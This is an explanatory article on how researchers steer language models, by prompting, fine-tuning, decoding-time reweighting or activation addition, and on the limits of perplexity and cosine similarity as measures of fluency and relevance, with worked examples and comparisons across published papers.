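# Judging the fluency and relevance of steered language-model text: perplexity, cosine similarity, human raters and LLM judges

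## How is a language model steered, and how is the result scored?

Steering a language model means changing a property of the text it writes, such as its topic, its sentiment or how abusive it is. A company can steer its chatbot by putting "answer politely" before every customer's question, and a researcher can steer a model by altering numbers inside the network while it runs. Anyone who proposes a steering method has to show that the text changed as intended. They also have to show that it is still readable and relevant to the prompt, because a model steered strongly enough towards weddings may write little except the word "wedding".

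Many papers use perplexity as a sign of fluency and cosine similarity as a sign of relevance. Perplexity measures how predictable the text is to a second language model, and cosine similarity measures how closely a numerical summary of the text matches that of the prompt. Both scores are automatic and inexpensive, while human raters cost far more and language models prompted to act as judges fall in between.

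### Tokens, probabilities and activations

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. How a word is split can depend on something as small as a space. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model, in its main steering experiments. In that model, "weddings" with a space before it is one token, while "Weddings" without the space is split into "W", "edd" and "ings".

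The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. A sampling program draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

The model turns its input into probabilities by passing it through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2-XL). At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token position (1,600 numbers per position in GPT-2-XL). The model computes its activations anew for each text, while its weights stay fixed after training, so someone can change the activations for one reply without changing the weights.

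### Four ways to steer

The easiest way to steer a model is through its prompt. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, steered towards a concept with openings such as "You are a chatbot that specializes in", followed by the concept's name. This works best on instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. A base model, trained only to predict text, may do the reverse. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, put a sentence before each prompt stating that the text to follow was not threatening, sexually explicit or profane. Adding this sentence raised the average toxicity of the base model OPT-6.7B's continuations of random prompts from 0.152 to 0.200.

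Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples. Macocco and colleagues trained a small add-on to the weights for 30 steps on 400 sentences about each concept. To remove toxicity, they had to collect 455 cases in which a mild continuation followed a very toxic opening, because training on harmless sentences alone does not teach a model how to continue a toxic prompt.

It is also possible to leave the model alone and reweight its next-token probabilities at decoding, just before the sampling program draws a token. Pei and colleagues run the model twice at each step, once on the plain prompt and once with an added prefix, for example one announcing that the text is threatening or profane. They then sample each token in proportion to

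$$P(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix, prompt})^{\alpha} \times P(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt})^{1-\alpha}$$

where α is the steering strength. At α = 1 this is ordinary prompting. At α = −1 it pushes away from the prefix. Suppose "idiot" has probability 0.05 on the plain prompt and 0.20 with the toxic prefix, while "and" has 0.10 either way. With α = −1, "idiot" gets a weight of 0.05² / 0.20 = 0.0125, a quarter of what it had, and "and" gets 0.10² / 0.10 = 0.10, exactly as before. (The weights then need rescaling so that they sum to one.) A negative instruction that failed as a prompt becomes usable as subtraction.

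The remaining option is to edit the activations. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) did this in *Plug and Play Language Models*, using a small classifier that recognises the wanted property. Before the model predicted each new token, they computed which way to move the stored activations for the earlier tokens to raise the classifier's score, then moved them three to ten small steps in that direction. On its own, this soon produces nonsense that the classifier scores highly, so they added a penalty for straying from the unsteered model's predictions and blended the steered and unsteered probabilities at the end.

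### Activation addition, step by step

Turner and colleagues dropped the classifier and the repeated optimisation. Their procedure needs two short prompts and some arithmetic:

1. Write two prompts that differ in the wanted property, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations at one chosen layer.
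3. Subtract the second set from the first. The difference is the steering vector.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as that layer, add the steering vector multiplied by the steering strength, and let the remaining layers finish the computation.

Steering changes the activations *h* at the chosen layer to *h* + *c*(*h*₊ − *h*₋), where *c* is the strength and *h*₊ and *h*₋ come from the two contrasting prompts. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional model with one number per position instead of 1,600. The user's prompt is "I love dogs", and its three words have the values 20, 35 and 5 at layer 6. The contrasting prompts are "wedding" and an empty string, and the vector *h*₊ − *h*₋ has the value 36 at the position of "I". With a strength of 1, the value for "I" rises from 20 to 56, and the other two values stay the same.

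This method adds the steering vector only at the opening positions of the prompt, as many as the contrasting prompts fill. It doesn't add the vector to new tokens, but they still change because attention, the part of each layer that carries information between positions, reads from the altered positions. With the vector for "Love" minus "Hate", GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

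The layer and the strength have no obvious right values, and in the paper they were found by trying out combinations. Strengths between 3 and 15 were typical. At a strength of 100, a vector meant to make the model write about weddings still did so, but in broken English.

Later methods still add a vector but compute it differently. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, average the difference over many pairs of prompts and add the result at every newly generated token. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, compare ten such methods and find that most fit one template, the old activation plus a strength times a fixed vector. They note that this strength has no upper limit and no stable meaning across models, layers and tasks, so a strength of 5 may have a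 small effect in one paper and a large effect in another. In their own method, the strength runs from 0, which leaves the activations unchanged, to 1, which applies the full change.

### What an evaluation has to measure

Three properties of the output matter, whatever the steering method. Target effect is how far the text shows the property that steering was meant to produce or remove. Fluency is how natural, grammatical and readable the text is, whatever it says. Relevance is how far it answers or continues the prompt. A text can do well on one of these and badly on another, as the invented continuations below show. The prompt is "My neighbour's dog barked all night." and the aim of steering is to bring up weddings.

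| Continuation | Target effect | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| I slept through my alarm and reached my sister's wedding an hour late. | yes | yes | yes |
| I knocked on her door this morning and asked her to keep it indoors. | **no** | yes | yes |
| Sister wedding I go no sleep because dog, bride she ask why eyes red. | yes | **no** | yes |
| The bride wore her grandmother's lace, and the band played until midnight. | yes | yes | **no** |

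A count of wedding words would pass every row but the second. A grammar check would pass every row but the third.

Some loss of relevance can be part of the steering task, so a lower relevance score does not necessarily mean that steering damaged the text. A model that has to turn a hostile film review into a friendly one must depart from the review's content, and Turner and colleagues call the loss of fluency and relevance in that task partly unavoidable. The score does not show how much of the loss the task required.

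Researchers do not use the word "relevance" consistently. Dathathri and colleagues had people judge "attribute relevance", meaning whether the text matched the wanted topic or sentiment, which is target effect. Turner and colleagues use "relevance" in one experiment for closeness to the prompt, and in another for whether GPT-3.5 judges the text to be about the target topic. Macocco and colleagues use "instruction following" for what others would call relevance.

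### Perplexity and its two uses

Take a continuation of *T* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*_T, written after a prompt *x*. A language model assigns each token a probability given everything before it. The surprise at a token is minus the natural logarithm of that probability: zero for a token that was certain, and larger the less likely it was. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

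Suppose a continuation has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their surprises are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the last token were a stranger one with probability 0.001, the perplexity would be 20, so one odd word can dominate the score of a short text.

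This is conditional perplexity. The model is given the prompt, but the average includes only the continuation's tokens. The formula has no term for grammar or sense. According to *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), perplexity measures how likely a sequence is under one distribution, not its quality or usefulness. The paper assesses quality separately, with a classifier that sorts text into high, medium and low.

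In steering papers, "perplexity" refers to two quite different measurements, so a reader has to check which model scored the text and who or what wrote it.

To judge fluency, researchers score the steered model's text with a reference model, which must not itself be steered. A steered model stuck on "wedding wedding wedding" gives the next "wedding" a probability near 1, so if it scored its own text, the perplexity would be near 1, the best possible. Macocco and colleagues use an external model, OLMo2-13B, because nobody knows in advance how steering has changed the steered model's probabilities. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses the model being steered, with the steering switched off, and scores only the first 50 tokens so that longer answers do not distort the comparison. It reports the average surprise without taking the exponential,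 because that figure is easier to read as the steering strength increases.

To test whether steering has made a model worse at predicting text, researchers measure its perplexity on fixed text written by people. Turner and colleagues sampled 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, half of them containing a wedding word, and measured the perplexity of GPT-2-XL with and without a wedding vector. They divided the steered perplexity by the unsteered one, so a ratio below 1 means steering made the text easier to predict. In a version of the experiment that also tested prompting, the vector gave a ratio of 0.875 on wedding-related sentences and 0.994 on unrelated ones. Putting the token "weddings" in front of each sentence gave 0.890 and 1.132. The vector therefore helped about as much as the prompt on wedding-related sentences, and it barely changed perplexity on unrelated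 ones, which the prompt made harder to predict.

That is good evidence about side effects on prediction but much weaker evidence about the steered model's own writing, which can be bad even when the model does well on OpenWebText. The model has sensible words before it at every step when it scores a human text, but when it generates text it has to continue from its own output, so a small mistake can lead to a larger one.

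### Cosine similarity

To compare two texts by meaning, researchers first turn each into a sentence embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that a trained encoder assigns to the whole text. The encoder's developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors *u* and *v*:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

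The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For *u* = (3, 4) and *v* = (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For *u* = (3, 4) and *v* = (4, −3), the numerator is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Doubling every entry of a vector doesn't change the similarity, because it depends only on the vectors' directions.

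The meaning of a cosine similarity score depends on which two texts are compared. Macocco and colleagues use the measure in three ways, with the same encoder each time. Similarity between the concept's name and a continuation measures target effect. Similarity between pairs of continuations from one steered model measures monotony, so a high value is bad. Only similarity between the prompt and its continuation serves as a proxy for relevance. Bad grammar affects these scores only to the extent that it changes the embedding.

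### Human ratings and LLM judges

A human rating is a person's answer to a set question about a text, on a scale fixed beforehand. The scale can be binary, as when Pei and colleagues asked paid workers to mark whether each continuation was non-toxic, whether it was fluent, and whether it was on-topic. In a larger study with a finer scale, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people on how strongly a steered text conveyed an emotion and how comprehensible it was. These ratings measure the target effect and something close to fluency, but not relevance.

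An LLM judge is a language model that receives the text, usually with the prompt, and instructions to score it on a written scale. Macocco and colleagues had OLMo2-32B give 0, 1 or 2 for each of concept, fluency and instruction following, using a scheme adapted from earlier work. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) has its judge give one number from 0 to 100 for how coherent an answer is in the context of the question. A 0 means the output is not valid language, a 50 means it rambles, and a 100 means it shows a clear grasp of the question and has no hallucinations. A single number like this mixes fluency with relevance and accuracy, so a reader can't tell from a low score alone whether the answer was garbled, off topic or inaccurate.

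### How the two scores became customary

Dathathri and colleagues (ICLR 2020) measured the fluency of steered GPT-2 text by its perplexity under GPT, OpenAI's 2018 model. They described perplexity as an automated measure of fluency but noted that others had questioned its use for open-ended text. So they also counted distinct words and phrases to catch repetition, and had three annotators rate the fluency of each sample from 1 to 5. They did not use cosine similarity. In the sentiment experiment, editing the activations barely changed perplexity, which was 41.8 against 42.1 for the unsteered model, but the average human fluency rating fell from 3.54 to 2.79.

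Pei and colleagues' 2023 paper uses both measures without the earlier caveat. It defines fluency as conditional perplexity under GPT-3 and relevance as cosine similarity between sentence embeddings. The paper also reports human ratings for the most toxic prompts, with 400 continuations for each of two methods. Under steering, perplexity rose from 62.9 to 69.1 and the share of texts that raters called fluent fell from 61.5% to 56.5%, so both measures showed a decline in fluency. The results for relevance conflicted, as cosine similarity fell from 0.272 to 0.253 while the share that raters called on-topic rose from 55.5% to 60%. With 400 texts per method, that rise could be due to chance, but the result hardly supports defining relevance as cosine similarity.

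Turner and colleagues adopted this setup when they revised their 2023 paper in October 2024. They ran the same kinds of test, for toxicity and sentiment, and compared their results with figures copied from the 2023 paper. They measured fluency by conditional perplexity under OpenAI's davinci-002, because the davinci model used for the copied figures was no longer available. They measured relevance by the cosine similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the continuation, using a small encoder called all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The protocol no longer included human raters.

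Both scores are still in use. Macocco and colleagues compute them for every method they test, though as low-compute supplements to an LLM judge. They describe the similarity between prompt and continuation as only a rough measure of whether the model did what the prompt asked.

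## What does low perplexity say about fluency?

Low perplexity means the reference model predicted the text well. Fluent text often has low perplexity because a model trained on human writing has learned which words tend to follow which. But text that repeats the same words over and over is also easy to predict, and strongly steered models often produce such text.

### How repetition lowers the score

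Perplexity depends on the average surprise per token, so many easy tokens can offset a few hard ones. Suppose a ten-token continuation opens with two tokens that each have a probability of 0.01, then repeats the pair four times, with a probability of 0.9 for each repeated token. The opening tokens have a surprise of 4.61 each and the repeated tokens 0.11 each. The average is 1.01, which gives a perplexity of about 2.7. A varied sentence whose ten tokens each have a probability of 0.1 gets a worse score, with a perplexity of 10. Repeating the pair five more times lowers the first continuation's perplexity further, to 1.7.

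Language models often assign high probabilities to repeated tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability the model assigns to the next one. This held for the vast majority of phrases tested, even those sampled at random.

Macocco and colleagues illustrate the problem with five continuations, which they scored under OLMo2-13B. The target concept was "carrot".

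| Continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", and so on | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about the carrot as a root and a source of vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about London's financial district and population | 14.41 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

Of the five examples, only the loop is broken, yet it has the lowest perplexity. The well-formed question has the highest, nearly twelve times the loop's. Five chosen examples can't show how often this happens, but across the whole experiment perplexity had no rank correlation with an LLM judge's fluency scores.

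### The likelihood trap

The problem was known before most steering papers adopted perplexity. Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 passages with each of several decoding methods, then computed their perplexity under the same model. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, and beam search tracks several candidate texts to find one with high overall probability. Pure sampling draws from the full distribution. Top-p sampling, which the paper introduced, draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The last column gives the share of passages that ended in a loop, with a phrase occurring at least three times in a row.

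| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Top-p sampling, *p* = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

The perplexity of human writing falls between that of repetitive loops and that of the incoherent text produced by pure sampling. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, not the lowest possible. They suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so they choose less predictable but more informative words. However, human-level perplexity doesn't guarantee quality. Pure sampling at an adjusted temperature (a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution) can also reach it, but they found the results less coherent than those of top-p sampling.

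Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, tested the same idea by asking 146 crowdworkers to rate the quality of 100 texts with widely varying probabilities under GPT-2. Ratings rose with probability up to a total log-probability of −58.09 and then fell, a pattern they call the likelihood trap. For a text of 30 tokens, the length they used in their main study, that log-probability is equivalent to a perplexity of about 7.

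Their examples include three continuations of a sentence about a company's phone menu. One copies the prompt back (log-probability −23), one makes sense (−86), and one is a string of garbled names (−229). If each has 30 tokens, their perplexities are about 2, 18 and 2,000.

Fewer than 0.5% of ordinary GPT-2 samples were more probable than the turning point, so an unsteered model that samples normally rarely passes it. A steered model that loops can pass it on prompt after prompt. The perplexity threshold of 7 doesn't apply to other reference models. The plain carrot text, for example, has a perplexity of 5.15 under OLMo2-13B but is still readable.

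### Length, style and training text

In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, one model both wrote and scored the text. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* by using GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 human-written texts from good and featured Wikipedia articles. The average perplexity was 412, but it fell to 4.84 when they repeated the last ten tokens of each text twelve times.

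In the same study, perplexity depended heavily on text length. Texts shorter than 25 tokens mostly scored between 100 and 1,000, and scores became fairly stable only above 100 tokens. One sentence about the emperor Nero's rulings had a perplexity of 77.3, and another about his wish for popularity had 187.9. Joined, they had a perplexity of 60.6, because each new word has more context to make it predictable. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), even a long run of nonsense words in front of a short, fluent sentence lowered the perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85.

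Steering papers usually give the reference model the prompt as well, for context. This helps little when the prompt is "Tell a story", one of the prompts Macocco and colleagues used. Steering can also change the length of replies, so a method that shortens them may look less fluent even if the text is no worse. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* scores only the first 50 tokens of each answer, which avoids this problem but misses any breakdown that starts later.

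Punctuation affects perplexity out of proportion to its importance for readers. When Wang and colleagues removed only the last punctuation mark from each text, average perplexity rose from 169 to 280. The starting value is different here because this test used the texts without a length filter. Perplexity probably rose because a final full stop is easy to predict, so removing it from a short text raises the average surprise per token. Cutting continuations off at a fixed number of tokens often removes the final full stop too.

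Rare words and unusual images raise perplexity even when they are used well. Macocco and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptive sentences, and the models then wrote in the same style. When asked to describe a sound, with socks as the target concept, one model wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". The fine-tuned models' text tended to have higher perplexity because it was more elaborate, so a comparison by perplexity would penalize fine-tuning for this style.

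A reference model also tends to assign lower perplexity to text that resembles its training data. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, report perplexities for two collections of human writing: 17.1 for OpenWebText and 56.9 for LM1B, which consists of news sentences. The usual scorer in their field is GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI trained on WebText, the collection that OpenWebText imitates. Differences in length and formatting may explain part of the gap. Still, successful steering towards legal prose or old-fashioned verse can by itself raise perplexity, and steering towards ordinary web prose can lower it.

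### The reference model and the sampling settings

A perplexity of 15 has no fixed meaning, because the score depends on which model computed it and how the text was sampled. Holtzman and colleagues kept the writing model the same and moved perplexity from 1.48 to 22.73 by changing only the decoding method. *Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) reports that perplexity also changes with the length of the text. When the program samples from only a few top tokens, perplexity falls as the text gets longer, and the text becomes repetitive. When it samples from very many, perplexity rises with length and the text becomes incoherent.

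Turner and colleagues' comparison of steering methods shows how perplexity can mislead. In their toxicity test, the unsteered model, OPT, had a perplexity of 8.9, and activation addition raised it to 13.8. The same table gives 54.3 for prompting and 51.7 and 56.6 for two versions of PREADD, Pei and colleagues' method of reweighting token probabilities. A reader would conclude from these figures that prompting and PREADD badly damage the text.

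But Turner and colleagues measured only the first two figures and copied the others from Pei and colleagues' paper. They sampled their own text with *p* = 0.3 and a penalty on tokens that had already appeared, and scored it with davinci-002. Pei and colleagues had used *p* = 1, no penalty, and an older davinci model. A *p* of 0.3 excludes most of the improbable tokens that raise perplexity, so the settings alone favour activation addition.

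Turner and colleagues disclose these differences in a reproducibility statement, but still treat the gap as a difference in fluency. They call PREADD's fluency in the sentiment test "7x worse" than the unsteered model's, which means dividing Pei and colleagues' figures of 67 to 68 by Turner and colleagues' own baseline of about 9. That ratio mixes PREADD's effect with the effects of the different sampling settings and scoring model. To separate them, Turner and colleagues would have needed an unsteered baseline measured the way Pei and colleagues measured PREADD.

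Repetition penalties also make papers harder to compare. Turner and colleagues used a penalty that discourages the loops that lower perplexity, while Macocco and colleagues sampled with *p* = 0.6 and no penalty. A steering vector that looks harmless under one setup could produce loops under the other.

### Averages over many texts

Perplexity has no upper limit, so a few texts with very high values can dominate an average. In Wang and colleagues' Wikipedia sample, the mean was 412 and the standard deviation was 3,546. When they repeated the final token of each text once, perplexity rose in 70% of the texts, but the mean fell to 235, presumably because a few extreme values fell sharply.

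Papers also average perplexity in different ways. *Open CDLM* (2026) and *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) average the surprise of all tokens across all texts, then take the exponential once. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) computes a perplexity for each text and averages those. Suppose ten texts have the same length, and nine have a perplexity of 10 while one has a perplexity of 1,000. The mean of the perplexities is 109, the pooled value is 16 and the median is 10.

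Averaging perplexity across outputs can also hide opposite failures. If a steered model repeats itself on half its prompts, with a perplexity of 2, and writes gibberish on the rest, with a perplexity of 18, the mean is 10, which a set of ordinary sentences could also have.

Nor does the average show whether a model writes the same thing every time. Much of the recent work on this concerns diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Franca and Tong split the average surprise of generated text into two parts:

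$$H(G, R) = H(G) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, R)$$

Here *G* is the distribution of texts from the generating model and *R* is the reference model's distribution. *H*(*G*, *R*) is the average surprise per text, so dividing it by the number of tokens and taking the exponential gives the perplexity. *H*(*G*) is the entropy of *G*, which is high when the generating model writes many different texts, and the last term measures how far *G* departs from *R*. Perplexity can therefore fall because *G* has moved closer to *R*, or because the generating model's texts have become less varied. A model that always writes the reference model's most probable text has the lowest possible perplexity.

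*Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) shows that a model can do best on perplexity and within-text variety together by repeating two fluent, varied documents, so measuring the variety of vocabulary within each text doesn't catch this repetition. With steered text, the prompt limits the problem somewhat, because a stock paragraph about weddings would have higher perplexity after a question about tax. But on broad prompts such as "Tell a story", repeating one good wedding paragraph could still give an excellent average perplexity.

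### Choosing between models

A theorem from January 2026 is easy to mistake for a proof that perplexity fails as a measure of fluency. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, study a model that has to copy a string of zeros and ones. Their main result has these assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the type behind GPT-2 and most chatbots, with "compact" position embeddings. Most common ways of telling such a model where each token stands meet this condition.
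- It always outputs the most probable symbol.
- There is an infinite bitstring of which it can copy every opening stretch correctly, and it gives each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half.

Under these assumptions, for any small margin ε, the model copies at least one string wrongly at every sufficiently large length, even though the average surprise of the correct answer is below −ln(1 − γ) + ε. If the model is certain of the string it copies well, this bound goes to zero, and the perplexity of the correct answers for the strings it copies wrongly approaches 1, the best possible value.

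The proof flips one bit of a long string that the model copies well. In a Transformer of this type, one changed symbol affects the output less and less as the input grows, so for a long enough input the model still outputs the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. That bit has a high surprise, but perplexity depends on the average over the whole string. If the string has 1,000 bits and the model gives the flipped bit a probability of 0.001 and every other bit a probability of 1, the average surprise is 0.007 and the perplexity is 1.007.

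Veličković and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small Transformer and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. As a string of zeros ending in a one grew longer, the chance of copying it correctly collapsed, while its perplexity approached that of the all-zero string.

They also show that perplexity can favour a less accurate model if it is less confident. A model that answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 0.99 has a perplexity of about 2.5 on the correct answers, because whenever it is wrong, it has given the correct answer a probability of only 0.01. A model that is right 70% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.7 has a perplexity of about 1.8. In an experiment on whether a bitstring contains an odd number of ones, lower perplexity closely tracked higher accuracy on strings as long as those in training (a correlation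 of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, when the training strings had no more than 16, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version of the model had one of the worst perplexities.

These results concern the choice between models on tasks with a right answer. Veličković and colleagues collected no fluency ratings, and a continuation of "Tell a story" has no correct version to copy. But averaging has the same effect on such continuations, so one ruined word in a long, otherwise predictable reply hardly changes its perplexity. The results also fit poorly with Macocco and colleagues' suggestion that perplexity may be better suited to comparing models than to judging single texts.

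### Scoring fixed text with the steered model

Steering researchers also use perplexity to test a steered model on fixed text. Turner and colleagues tested a wedding vector in GPT-2-XL on 300,000 OpenWebText documents. They added the vector at layer 16 with a strength of 1 and ignored predictions at the positions where they had added it. The vector lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings and hardly affected it on others. They also grouped the documents by their share of wedding words, such as "bride" and "honeymoon", and computed a perplexity ratio for each group. The larger the share, the more the vector lowered perplexity.

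Turner and colleagues' ratio of 0.875 for wedding-related sentences means that the average token in them became about 14% more probable. To check that the gain came from relevant words, they looked at individual tokens in 500 documents. The probability of "bride" rose about fivefold. Most of the other large increases were also for wedding words, but "OG" and "08" had large increases too. The largest decrease was about 30%, for "Image".

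*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, steered for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Web pages were poor test material for a model trained to answer questions, and the questions had no reference answers, so the researchers measured how much less probable steering made the unsteered model's own answers. At a strength of 1, perplexity rose on almost all topics. They conclude that steering vectors harm performance even at low strengths.

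That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. If the answers are random samples from the unsteered model, no other model can give them a higher probability on average, so the steered model could at best have matched the unsteered one. A vector that makes the model more honest should also make its old, less honest answers less probable. Hao and colleagues describe the measure as an approximation to the distance between the steered and unsteered models. It shows that steering changed the model, but it can't distinguish damage from the intended change.

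Neither experiment tests text written by a steered model, because people wrote the OpenWebText documents and the unsteered model wrote the answers about traits. A steered model could pass both tests and still get stuck repeating itself when it generates text.

### What perplexity does catch

Perplexity is still useful for detecting text that is incoherent but not repetitive. The garbled phone-menu continuation from Zhang and colleagues had about a hundred times the perplexity of the sensible one. People in their study rated more probable text more highly over most of the range, and in Holtzman and colleagues' experiment the incoherent output of pure sampling had much higher perplexity than human writing. If a strong steering vector makes replies incoherent, perplexity will usually rise sharply.

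Perplexity also takes little compute, because the reference model can score a text in a single pass without generating anything (*Generative Frontiers*, 2026). A researcher can therefore check thousands of continuations at every steering strength, which would be expensive with human raters. The score is repeatable, since the same text and reference model give the same number, provided the model stays available. A researcher who has downloaded the model's weights doesn't depend on a company to keep it running, unlike users of OpenAI's older davinci model.

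Text with no grammar can have low perplexity if it is repetitive enough. Franca and Tong wrote a program that repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens of OpenWebText in order of frequency. The output begins with commas, "the", "to" and "of", and has no grammar. Its perplexity was 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web text and lower than the 20.7 of Plaid, a trained diffusion model. This is probably because, after the first round, the reference model can predict each token from the previous round. The output also passes a check for varied vocabulary, because it uses 400 different tokens equally often. Steering methods are unlikely to produce such a list, but if a steered model repeated a long garbled passage, the repetition would lower the text's perplexity in the same way.

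## What does high cosine similarity say about relevance?

A high cosine similarity between a prompt and its continuation usually means that they share a topic or some wording. A low score can therefore reveal that the continuation has drifted to another subject. But a continuation that restates the prompt can score higher than one that answers it. Much of this comes from how developers train the encoders.

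### How an encoder turns a text into a vector

Macocco and colleagues, for example, use Hugging Face's encoder *all-mpnet-base-v2*. It splits a text into word pieces and, for each piece, computes a vector of 768 numbers that depends on the surrounding words. It then averages these vectors and scales the result to length 1. By default it uses only the first 384 word pieces, which is plenty for the 100-token continuations in Macocco and colleagues' experiment but too few for a long essay.

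The encoder's developers started from a Microsoft language model and trained it further on 1.17 billion pairs of texts that belong together. About 62% of the pairs come from Reddit comments. Others match a question with its answer, or a title with the text below it. At each step, the encoder receives a text *a* and a set of candidates, one of which is its true partner *b*. Training reduces this loss:

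$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{e^{\,s\cos(a,\,b)}}{\sum_j e^{\,s\cos(a,\,b_j)}}$$

The sum covers all the candidates, and *s* is a fixed number that sharpens the differences between them. Suppose *s* is 10 and there are three candidates. The true partner has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with *a*, and the others have 0.3 and 0.1. The fraction is then 0.95, so the loss is small. If a wrong candidate had the highest similarity, the loss would be large, and training would move the true partner closer to *a* and the wrong one further away.

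Training on the question-and-answer pairs helps the encoder measure relevance, because it learns to place a reply near its question even when the two share few words. But the wrong candidates are random texts, mostly on other topics, so the encoder can usually identify the correct match by topic alone and rarely has to account for negation or who did what to whom.

The smaller encoder that Turner and colleagues use is five times faster than the larger one but slightly less accurate, according to *Pretrained Models*, a page in the documentation for Sentence Transformers, the software library for both encoders.

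### Negation and word order

Averaging the vectors discards their order, though some information about order survives because each vector depends on its neighbours. For short phrases, the result may be little more than the sum of the words' vectors. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) tested encoders from Google and Mistral and found that the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" matches the vector for "red ball" nearly as well as the vector for the paraphrase "red-colored ball" does.

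Negation often changes the vector less than rewording does. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) tested the same encoder as Macocco and colleagues. "Global warming is real" had a similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". They also tested the encoder on a search benchmark where each item has two contrasting queries and two documents, and the encoder must rank the documents correctly for both queries. It succeeded on 8% of items, while guessing would give 25%. An encoder that ranks the documents the same way for both queries always fails the item, so it can score below chance.

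Newer encoders make similar mistakes. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared a headline about polar bear DNA and obesity with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders gave the negation the higher score, and the ninth scored the two equally. Cao also ran the comparison on a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Even among the pairs with the highest ratings, the negated sentence scored higher than the paraphrase about 23% of the time.

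Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, seem to have found the opposite, since negation was the easiest of their four tests. They changed the meaning of English sentences while keeping most of the words, then checked whether 14 encoders placed a translation of the original closer to the original than to the altered version. The encoders had more trouble when the researchers swapped who did what to whom, or replaced a word with its opposite or a more general one ("penguin" with "bird"). No encoder passed every test, and accuracy was about 15% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences.

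The difference probably comes from the wording. In Michail and colleagues' test, the original and the altered sentence are worded almost alike, so even a tiny difference in similarity is enough to pass. In Cao's test, the paraphrase uses new words while the negation keeps the old ones. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) separated wording from meaning by using reversals and faithful paraphrases with matched amounts of shared wording. The best two of nine encoder set-ups scored the paraphrase above the reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons, although the set-up taken from a working product did no better than chance. The test had only 80 pairs, but it suggests that good encoders represent negation and that differences in wording normally outweigh it.

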